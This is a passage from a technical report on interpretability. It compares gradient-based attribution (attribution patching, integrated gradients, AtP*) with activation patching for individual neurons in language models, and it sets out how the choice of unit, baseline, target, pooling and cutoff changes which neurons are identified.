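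In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that saturated attention was one of two main causes of false negatives in attribution patching. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It changes only the scores of queries and keys, so if an MLP neuron acts by altering a later head's query, the neuron's score still depends on the flat slope of the saturated softmax.

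The model's final softmax causes the same problem when the target is a log probability. For example, a model choosing between two tokens might give the correct one a logit lead of 7, with one neuron contributing 8 to that lead. Removing the neuron lowers the correct token's log probability by 1.31, but the neuron's gradient score is only 0.007. With the logit difference as the target, the score would be exactly 8.

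### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation as the other cause of false negatives. A neuron's output affects the logits directly through the residual stream, but later layers also read it and may shift the logits in the opposite direction. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so removing the neuron lowers the logit by 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the score is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

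Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives a score of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.1. The result is 10.9 / 10 = 1.09. The neuron no longer looks unimportant, though the result is this close to the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here.

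To check whether cancellation caused the low scores, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that oppose each other.

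### Normalisation and coarse integration

A normalisation layer divides out the size of the residual stream, so making the vector 10% longer does not change the result. The gradient through the layer is therefore zero in the direction of the vector itself. Deleting the entire stream at that point is a change in exactly this direction, so it gets a score of zero even though it changes the layer's output. A single neuron's output vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so this problem should be much smaller for neurons.

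In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each normalisation layer in the GPT-2 models with a linear one, then fine-tuned the models to recover most of their performance. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, although earlier work had led them to expect that it would. Most of its error must therefore come from nonlinearities other than normalisation, at least in these models.

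The same experiment suggests that freezing the divisor, as RelP does, can make estimates inaccurate. Baroni and colleagues used a frozen divisor to estimate each attention head's direct effect on the logits in the original GPT-2 Small, and the average error was 49% of the average effect. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero.

Integrated gradients can avoid saturation only if some of the sample points fall where the slope is steep. With five evenly spaced points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the saturation example scores 0.8 instead of 1. If the rise is five times steeper, as in F = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5h), F stops rising at h = 0.2. All five points lie beyond that, so the score is 0. A deep model has many bends like this, so the slope can change abruptly along the path and averaging a few samples can give a noisy score.

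More integration steps do not always reduce the error. Zhang and Wang integrated along the path of one attention head at a time, which in theory gives the exact effect of patching that head. On Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that ask for facts, ten-step integration and the five-step curvature correction had almost identical errors of 40.6% and 40.7%. Both calculations had probably converged, so the remaining error seems more likely to come from numerical precision, or a mismatch with the patched run, than from too few steps.

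### Early comparisons with activation patching

Nanda made the original comparison in *Attribution Patching*, which came from a project at Anthropic. He ran both methods on GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". The gradient estimates were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP block. They were good for the outputs of the other MLP blocks, for attention heads, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns.

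Nanda attributed this to size, since a linear approximation works well for changes that are small relative to the residual stream. The first MLP block is an exception because it acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings, which need not vary smoothly. The comparison did not report results for individual neurons. Nanda guessed that the method would do badly on circuits that depend heavily on MLPs, and recommended it only for generating hypotheses to test by other means.

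Kramár and colleagues tested neurons in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They patched every neuron to measure its true effect, then counted the forward passes needed to find the most important neurons by checking them in order of score. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients. On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing in the comparison prompt, it ranked a few important neurons far too low. GradDrop raised the rankings of the worst of these. These errors made little difference when the goal was to find only 90% of the top neurons.

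The AtP\* paper also tested a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an". Cancellation depends on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs removed much of GradDrop's advantage. For neurons, the paper recommended the full corrected method, AtP\*, on single pairs and plain attribution patching on larger sets. It compared only rankings and did not report how close the scores came to the true effects.

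Gradient scores may still miss some important neurons, so one proposed method limits how large the missed effects could be. The researcher patches many random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average for subsets that exclude it. A t-test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside, say, the 1,024 with the highest scores. This assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so the limit is less trustworthy when components strongly interact.

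### Errors measured on individual neurons

In 2026, Zhang and Wang measured the error directly. They replaced one token in a prompt with a random one, patched components one at a time, and used the log probability of the correct next token as the target. The table gives their median errors.

| Component | Model | Plain score | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before its activation function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
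| | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention head | Four models | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron just before its activation function has exactly the same effect as patching it just after. The gradient scores differ only because the one taken before the activation function has to approximate that function by a straight line. Scoring the activation after the function, which is how this report defines a neuron, therefore avoids most of the error without changing the effect being estimated.

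This is in tension with Zhang and Wang's main claim, that most of the error comes from the network downstream and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. As part of their evidence, they report errors above 750% when the score is corrected with the activation function's own curvature, ½f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's value before the activation function f and δ is the change in z. But by the chain rule, this term must be multiplied by the downstream gradient to give its effect on the target, and the formula as printed omits that factor. The large errors are therefore weak evidence about how much error the activation function causes.

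Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched every MLP neuron in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which are larger and more recent models with gated neurons. They used matched pairs of prompts and measured effects on the difference between two logits. For each layer, they divided the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true effects. In Gemma, plain attribution patching had an error of 1.5% on indirect object identification, 1.8% on facts and 1.4% on subject–verb agreement. It took about 0.3 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds.

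These figures are not directly comparable with the 4 to 6% in the table. A ratio of sums gives most weight to neurons with large effects, while a median weights all neurons equally. Matched prompts also tend to change activations less than a random token does, and a logit difference avoids the final softmax.

The remaining errors were small but widespread. On the factual prompts, it took 5,664 exact measurements of the highest-scoring neurons to bring the total error below 1%. Many of the errors on a given prompt had the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues measured 64 neurons across the range of scores and shifted all the unmeasured scores by the median error. They spent another 192 measurements on the highest-scoring neurons. In Gemma, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements alone. Using AtP\* to choose which neurons to measure made almost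 no difference. On the factual prompts, the error went from 1.725% to 1.721%.

These results are encouraging for someone searching for functional neurons, because after 256 exact measurements in a layer, the ten neurons with the largest effects were almost always identified correctly. But the result applies to replacing one neuron at a time with its value from a similar prompt. Zeroing a neuron can be a bigger change. For attention heads in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.9% with activations from other prompts and 13.2% with zeros, although in Pythia-410M zeros gave the smaller error.

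Averaging gradient scores over prompts reduces errors that change sign from prompt to prompt, such as some cancellations, but not errors that recur. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues found that an attention head's error on one half of the prompts predicted its error on the other half, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.81.

### The dispute over whether the errors matter

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter in practice. Some who have used both methods say that gradient attributions, especially integrated gradients, nearly match the results of ablating each component, and they say this is why attribution patching replaced slower searches. Others object that the gradient vanishes where a softmax is saturated, which is where the network is most confident. A method that gives low scores there would miss what the network has learned to do most reliably, which may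 be the most important part to explain.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) presents a method that splits a network's weights into components and uses gradient attributions to decide which components each input needs. In earlier versions, the team tried ablating components individually and noticed little difference from using gradients, though mostly in a small hand-coded model. They expected plain gradients to fall short in larger networks or other architectures. The interpretability company Goodfire describes later methods in the same line of work as ablation-based.

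The strongest recent evidence of failure comes from robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect, while activation patching showed a negative one. However, the experiment patched whole layers, and Nanda had already found the approximation to be poor for large components.

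For individual neurons and matched prompts, the measurements mostly support the view that gradient scores approximate the effect of removing a neuron. Saturation is still a valid objection, since Kramár and colleagues observed it in queries and keys. The neuron-level studies report errors by task and model, not by how confident the model was, so their averages could hide errors caused by saturation.

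### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that applies even to scores computed exactly, so more accurate integration would not remove it. The limit covers methods that are both complete, as defined earlier, and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. The baseline may be a single input or a set of inputs.

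Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear. The theorem applies when a user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one input feature from its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of that change, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, no test based on the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

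A one-variable example shows why. Between h = 0 and h = 2, integrated gradients give F(2) − F(0), regardless of the values F takes in between. Functions with the same score can therefore have different slopes at h = 2. The saturated function above scores 1 and is flat there, while h/2 scores 1 and is rising. A function that rises from 0 to 2 at h = 1 and then drops to 1 at h = 2 also scores 1, but is falling.

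In all three cases, though, zeroing h costs exactly 1, as the score indicates. The theorem is about small movements near the actual value, while ablation often moves a neuron all the way to the baseline. It therefore does not by itself show that complete scores fail to predict ablation. That problem appears once there are two neurons. Suppose both have an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0, and both move together along the path:

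| Target | Integrated gradients, each neuron | Gradient times activation, each neuron | Drop after zeroing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁h₂ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The complete score is ½ whether removing one neuron eliminates all of the output, half of it or none. Gradient times activation matches the effect of removal exactly here because each target is linear in each neuron separately, but it is no longer exact under saturation.

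Bilodeau and colleagues proved their theorem for input features. It extends naturally to a hidden layer if one treats the layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network, as layer integrated gradients do, and if the rest of the network is flexible enough to meet the same condition. The extension is less clear for conductance, whose scores also depend on how earlier layers change the neurons' activations along the path. The theorem does not apply to attribution patching or gradient times activation, because neither is complete.

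It is also a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist but not that a particular trained model is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, which is evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived cases. They recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which for neurons means ablation.

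Another response is to train the scores directly on the task they are meant for, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does. Learned scores need not be complete or linear, so the theorem does not apply to them. They still cannot represent combined effects. For the last target in the table, removing either neuron alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 1, so no pair of scores can match the individual effects and also add up to the combined one.

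## How the unit, baseline, target and pooling decide which neurons are found

On matched prompts, a neuron's gradient score is usually close to the effect of replacing its activation. But even with exact measurements of these effects, a researcher would have to choose which units to replace, what to replace them with, which output metric to use, and how to combine results across prompts and tokens. Each choice changes what the score measures and can change which neurons are found.

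### The unit

Suppose a neuron adds 1 to each of four coordinates of the MLP output, and the target is the sum of those coordinates. Removing the neuron lowers the target by 4, while removing one coordinate lowers it by 1. Both measurements are exact, but all four coordinates are needed to account for the neuron's effect. In a real model, a neuron can write to thousands of coordinates.

Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of their four tasks pairs prompts that call for different verb forms, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). For each task, they scored units on 300 pairs and selected the highest-scoring ones. On 40 held-out pairs, they kept the selected units, ablated all the others by setting them to their mean activations, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. They rescaled this difference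 into a faithfulness score, which is 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model with every unit ablated. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the selected units and keeping the rest, for which the ideal score is 0.

With integrated gradients, this produced the hundredfold gap mentioned earlier between circuits of activations and circuits of output coordinates. The gap was roughly the same in Gemma-2-2B. With RelP, about 200 activations in Llama were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. The team needed about as few units with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once.

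The choice of unit also affected where the function seemed to be. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model. A researcher who looked only at output coordinates might conclude that Llama computes agreement almost entirely in its last layers.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. In a larger circuit of 500 units for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times, with scores of 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars". Counting this way also increases the number of candidates, since 458,752 neurons at five words make about 2.3 million.

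Coarser units include parts that the function may not need. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system that lets researchers switch off either a whole cell type or the connections from one type to another. In six trained versions of the model, Dhawan found small sets of cell types that preserved the tuning of the motion-detecting cells. These sets added 71 to 164 classes of connection to a common core, but Dhawan could remove 74 to 91% of the added classes and still meet the same criterion.

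Language models show a similar effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five small Pythia models for the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that let the model copy a sequence. The circuit's measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, as some evaluations do, than when they kept only the selected connections.

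### What the baseline treats as absence

The baseline defines what it means for a neuron's contribution to be missing. For example, three neurons might be active on the prompt "86 + 15 =", each adding its activation directly to the target, so that all scores are exact. The first neuron has an activation of 4 on every prompt. The second has an activation of 3 on arithmetic and 0 on other text. The third has an activation of 2 when the second number in the prompt ends in 5, and 0 otherwise. Arithmetic is so rare in general text that the mean activation of the second and third neurons is practically 0. The counterfactual prompt is "86 + 16 =".

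| Neuron | Zero baseline | Mean over general text | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Active when the number ends in 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each baseline puts a different neuron first.

A zero baseline treats an inactive neuron as contributing nothing, so it gives credit to neurons that are active on every prompt, even if they are unrelated to the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism for images, where zero baselines conflate "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that zero activation has no special meaning. This applies especially to gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, so zero may lie in the middle of their range.

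A mean baseline uses a neuron's average activation to represent its absence, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If they are all arithmetic prompts, the arithmetic neuron has a mean of 3 and a score of 0. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. A neuron that is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the others has a mean of 1, which might affect later layers in a way that neither 0 nor 2 would.

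A counterfactual baseline removes only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation finds the parts that represent the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact the model recalls. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use one kind of counterfactual prompt that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and another that swaps its content.

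Han and colleagues used pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" to find addition neurons, so their scores favour neurons that help determine which sum is right. A neuron that detects an addition problem and has the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model cannot add without it.

Some tasks have no natural counterfactual, and ordinary language models have no built-in value that represents missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an exception for inputs. Its model learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask token comes to represent missing information and makes a meaningful baseline. Arora and colleagues had to use zero as the baseline when they repeated their agreement experiments without the paired prompts. Using activations still gave much smaller circuits than using output coordinates, so that finding does not depend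 on matched pairs.

### When the score and the removal use different baselines

A score built for one baseline may poorly estimate what happens under another. Dhawan tested this in the fly model, which has only 604 classes of connection, each covering all the contacts from one cell type to another. That is few enough to remove each class and measure the effect. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the model and for two behaviours, both responses to moving patterns. Dhawan replaced the connection's signal with zero, its mean on other movies, or its signal during the other behaviour.

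Even the exact effects depended heavily on the replacement. On average, the three replacements shared only 6.6 of their 20 most important connections for one behaviour and 5.3 for the other.

Dhawan then compared the exact effects with integrated gradients and with edge attribution patching, which is attribution patching applied to connections. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the two behaviours, where 1 means the score ranks all connections correctly.

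| Replacement in the exact test | Attribution patching built for zero | Attribution patching built for the same replacement | IG built for zero | IG built for the same replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean on other movies | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Signal from the other behaviour | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The correlation for a mismatched baseline stays low even when the hundreds of connections that hardly matter are left out. When Dhawan compared only the 100 connections with the largest effects under mean replacement, attribution patching built for zero reached 0.13, against 0.78 for the version built for the mean. Integrated gradients may do worse than attribution patching here because its path changes all 604 connections together, while the exact test replaces one at a time.

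The mismatch harmed the search for important connections much less. Under every combination, a connection from the true top 20 outscored a randomly chosen other connection more than 91% of the time, but the 20 highest-scoring connections included only about 9 to 13 of the true top 20. Dhawan concludes that such scores can be used to find important connections under any of these baselines, but their sizes are meaningful only for the intervention they were built for.

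The experiment tests connections in a small recurrent vision network, so its numbers may not carry over to neurons in a language model. Related evidence from language models comes from the benchmark of heads and blocks described earlier, where Arora and colleagues list an average error of 0.08 for attribution patching with counterfactual values and 0.15 with mean values. The benchmark's own test inserts counterfactual values, which favours the first version. Similarly, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that in tests that delete pixels from an image, the value that replaces the pixels determines which attribution methods get the best possible result, even for a linear model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are both optimal when the replacement value is zero, but random noise favours other methods.

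Replacing signals with their mean values can also make an inadequate circuit look adequate. When Dhawan averaged a connection's signal over the same movie used in the test, the average still contained information about that movie, so the replacement values supplied the answer. A search then found apparently adequate circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of these circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the part of the network that reads out the motion.

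### The target

The choice of target determines whether a neuron gets credit for raising the logits of the right and wrong answers alike. In the prompt about John and Mary from the previous section, the right answer is "Mary". Suppose the model chooses between "Mary", "John" and "the", and that without two of its neurons, the logits of these words are 0, 0 and 3. A "name" neuron adds 3 to both names, and a "Mary" neuron adds 2 to "Mary" alone, so the final logits are 5 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 3 for "the".

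| Target | Intact model | Drop without the name neuron | Drop without the Mary neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.24 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These are the exact effects of removing each neuron. The first three targets rank the name neuron higher, while the logit difference gives it a score of zero. A gradient score behaves the same way, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and the neuron's effects on the two names cancel.

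Matched prompts cancel shared processing in a second way. If the comparison prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to", the right answer is "John", but the model still has to produce a name. The name neuron then has the same activation on both prompts and scores zero whichever target is used. With a zero baseline, only a logit-difference target would exclude it.

Whether to exclude the name neuron depends on the function being studied. Someone who wants to know how the model picks the right name can ignore it, but someone who wants every neuron needed to complete the sentence cannot. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scores neurons by the probability of the answer with a zero baseline, so the scores include any neuron that helps to produce the answer. Han and colleagues' scores use a logit difference and a counterfactual prompt, which leaves out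 most of the contribution from neurons that support both of the answers being compared.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, partly because each component adds to the logits, while its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A single logit is less reliable because adding the same amount to every logit changes that logit without changing any probability.

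The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer becomes less likely, even if the right one does not become more likely. Suppose a researcher inserts activations into a run on the comparison prompt, where the model strongly favours the answer now counted as wrong. Any replacement that merely damages the model will weaken that preference and look like a contribution to the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

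A probability target can also miss neurons that suppress the right answer. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.99, removing a neuron that lowers its logit by 2 raises the logit difference by 2 but the probability by less than 0.01. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) makes the same argument about negative components. But using logits does not solve the problem for every method. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits, and acknowledges that its method misses attention heads known to suppress the right name in this task.

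The target can also change which layers seem to matter. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) scored neurons in Llama-7B by how much adding each one's output to the residual stream raised the probability of the right answer if the model stopped there. This method needs no gradients. The highest-scoring neurons were in layers 23 to 31. With log probability instead, the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 17 to 31.

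To explain this, they moved in 60 equal steps from the vector at the start of the model to the one at the end. The log probability rose steadily over roughly the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mostly in the last 20. A neuron that raises the probability of an answer from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets a high score with log probability but a very low one with probability. Yet zeroing the top ten neurons for each prompt did similar damage with either score, lowering the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2% with the log-probability scores and to 10.0% with the probability scores.

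These differences are mostly not due to approximation error. In one test, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had an average error of 38.9% with a logit difference and 40.9% with either a probability or a log probability. The errors might be less similar for sizes of change they didn't test.

Some tasks have many right answers. For example, any number above 41 correctly completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones as its target. With this target, a neuron that only shifts probability from "50" to "60" scores zero, because both endings are valid.

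### Pooling over prompts

A neuron's score on a single prompt is weak evidence of its role in a task, so researchers average over many prompts. If a neuron scores +1 on half of them and −1 on the rest, its signed average is 0 and its average absolute score is 1. It would therefore miss a list ranked by signed average but might top one ranked by average absolute score.

Subject-verb agreement provides an example of such a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and adds its activation to the logit of "are". The baseline is the paired prompt with the other grammatical number. If the target is the logit of "are", the neuron scores (1 − 0) × 1 = +1 on plural prompts and (0 − 1) × 1 = −1 on singular ones, so the signed average is 0. If the target is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, the gradient on singular prompts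 is −1, because "are" is the wrong verb there. The neuron then scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = +1 on singular prompts, and the signed average is +1. Arora and colleagues use signed averages with a target of the second kind, so they would keep this neuron.

Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. To measure cancellation, they divide the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of the absolute effects and subtract the result from 1. This cancellation ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, as in the example. They report frequent cancellation across prompts for indirect object identification.

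Taking absolute values before averaging stops random errors from cancelling. A neuron with no effect whose estimated scores are +0.1 and −0.1 equally often gets an average absolute score of 0.1, the same as a neuron that contributes 0.1 every time. The signed average better estimates how much a neuron raises the target over the whole dataset, while the absolute average measures how much the neuron changes the target on a typical prompt, in either direction. Reporting both would reveal neurons whose role changes from prompt to prompt.

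### Pooling over tokens

Each neuron also has a separate activation at every token, and the same problem occurs within a single prompt. The table shows three neurons on an eight-token prompt.

| Scores at the eight tokens | Signed sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at one token, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 at every token | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 at one token, −5 at another, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 10 | 5 |

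Each rule ranks a different neuron first. A sum favours neurons with small effects across all tokens, while a maximum favours neurons with a large effect at one token. The study of cultural neurons uses the largest signed score. If a neuron strongly lowers the answer's probability at one token and slightly raises it at another, this rule ranks it by the small positive score.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both effects for connections in GPT-2 Small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across tokens changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with a 3.9% difference when the same rule was applied to different subsets of the data. Replacing the sum of absolute scores with the maximum changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets. These connections are between large components, so the figures for neurons could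 be higher or lower.

Haklay and colleagues instead score each connection separately at each position. On the task about years, this gave similar faithfulness with far fewer connections. It works only if a position has the same role in every prompt, which is true of prompts written from one template but not of ordinary text. For other prompts, they label spans by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and add up the scores within each span.

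### Where to cut the list

Finally, researchers have to decide how many neurons to keep. They can take a fixed number or share, such as Han and colleagues' top 0.1%, or keep every neuron above a threshold, as Arora and colleagues did for state capitals.

The two rules fail in different ways. Suppose two neurons each contribute 40% of the target on one prompt, and 100 neurons each contribute 1% on another. Taking the top ten selects eight nearly irrelevant neurons along with the right two on the first prompt, and an arbitrary ten of the 100 on the second. A 5% threshold selects the right two on the first prompt but none on the second, although those 100 neurons together account for the whole target.

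A threshold set as a share of the target also depends on arbitrary properties of the target. For state capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the target. Adding a positive constant to every logit would not change the model's predictions, but it would raise the cut-off and could shorten the list of selected neurons. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

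*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, acknowledges that its cut-off for one attribution method is inherently arbitrary and that other thresholds could give circuits of markedly different sizes. Arora and colleagues avoid relying on a single cut-off in their agreement experiments by plotting faithfulness against the number of units kept. The curve shows whether faithfulness jumps after a few neurons or rises gradually over thousands, which a list of fixed length would not show.

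## Why a high score does not separate one function from another

Each attribution score refers to one target, whatever cutoff a researcher uses to select neurons. A score of 0.9 on addition means that the neuron contributed 0.9 to the addition target. It doesn't measure the neuron's contribution to verb agreement or to naming a capital city, because the researcher didn't take the gradient of those targets. A neuron that ranks first for one task can therefore also rank first for a dozen others.

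### Subtracting one task's scores from another's

Suppose three neurons have the following scores on two tasks, and each score exactly equals the drop in the target after zeroing that neuron.

| | Task A | Task B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Neuron 1 has the highest score for both tasks, and removing it lowers performance on B nearly as much as on A. A researcher who studied only task A would call it an A neuron, and ablation would seem to confirm this, since removing it lowers performance on A more than twice as much as removing neuron 2 does. Subtracting B's scores from A's puts neuron 2 first for A, and subtracting A's scores from B's puts neuron 3 first for B.

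Subtraction only makes sense if the two tasks' scores are on the same scale. If B's scores were half as large (0.4, 0 and 0.25), the differences would be 0.5, 0.4 and −0.25, and neuron 1 would again rank first for A. The scales could differ if one target is a logit and the other a probability, or if the model is more confident on one task. Dividing each task's scores by their sum would correct the ranking in this example.

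Negative scores cause a different problem. A fourth neuron that scores 0 on A and −0.6 on B would have a difference of 0.6 and rank first for A, even though A does not use it.

Subtraction also removes contributions that the two tasks share. Neuron 2 supplies only 0.4 of the 1.3 that the three neurons contribute to A, and neuron 1 supplies the rest. The new ranking therefore finds the neurons that distinguish A from B, which may not be the ones that matter most for A. It also compares A only with B, so neuron 2 could matter just as much for some task C that nobody scored.

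### When no selection of neurons separates two tasks

Subtraction works in that example because neuron 2 is used only for A and neuron 3 only for B. Some functions use the same neurons. Suppose the output for task A is h₁ + h₂ and the output for task B is h₁ − h₂. When h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the output is 4 for A and 2 for B.

Both targets are linear, so gradient times activation gives each neuron's exact contribution. Neuron 1 scores 3 on both tasks, and neuron 2 scores 1 on A and −1 on B. The absolute scores differ between the neurons only because their activations differ. Subtracting each neuron's absolute score on B from its absolute score on A gives zero for both neurons. Subtracting signed scores gives 2 for neuron 2, which would classify it as an A neuron, even though removing it lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1.

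| Neurons set to zero | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

None of the possible selections brings A to 0 while leaving B at 2. A more accurate attribution method would not help, because the scores are already exact.

Changing both neurons, without setting either to zero, can still separate the two functions. Setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to −1 makes A equal to 0 and keeps B at 2. This removes the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1), which A depends on, and keeps the part along (1, −1), which B depends on.

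A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French, and a neuron that responds to several features is polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They start with two features that have one neuron each, then rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but no information is lost and the directions are still at right angles. In a real MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

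In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition in which the features' directions overlap, but a single decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

The smallest example has one neuron and two features, each of which is usually 0 and occasionally 1. The neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the two ReLUs explain about 99% of each feature's variance.

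A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so one neuron could in principle carry two functions, one for each sign. Gradient times activation would give it full credit for the first function on inputs with the first feature, and for the second function on inputs with the second feature. Both scores would be correct, but ablating the neuron would remove both functions, and there is no other neuron to choose instead.

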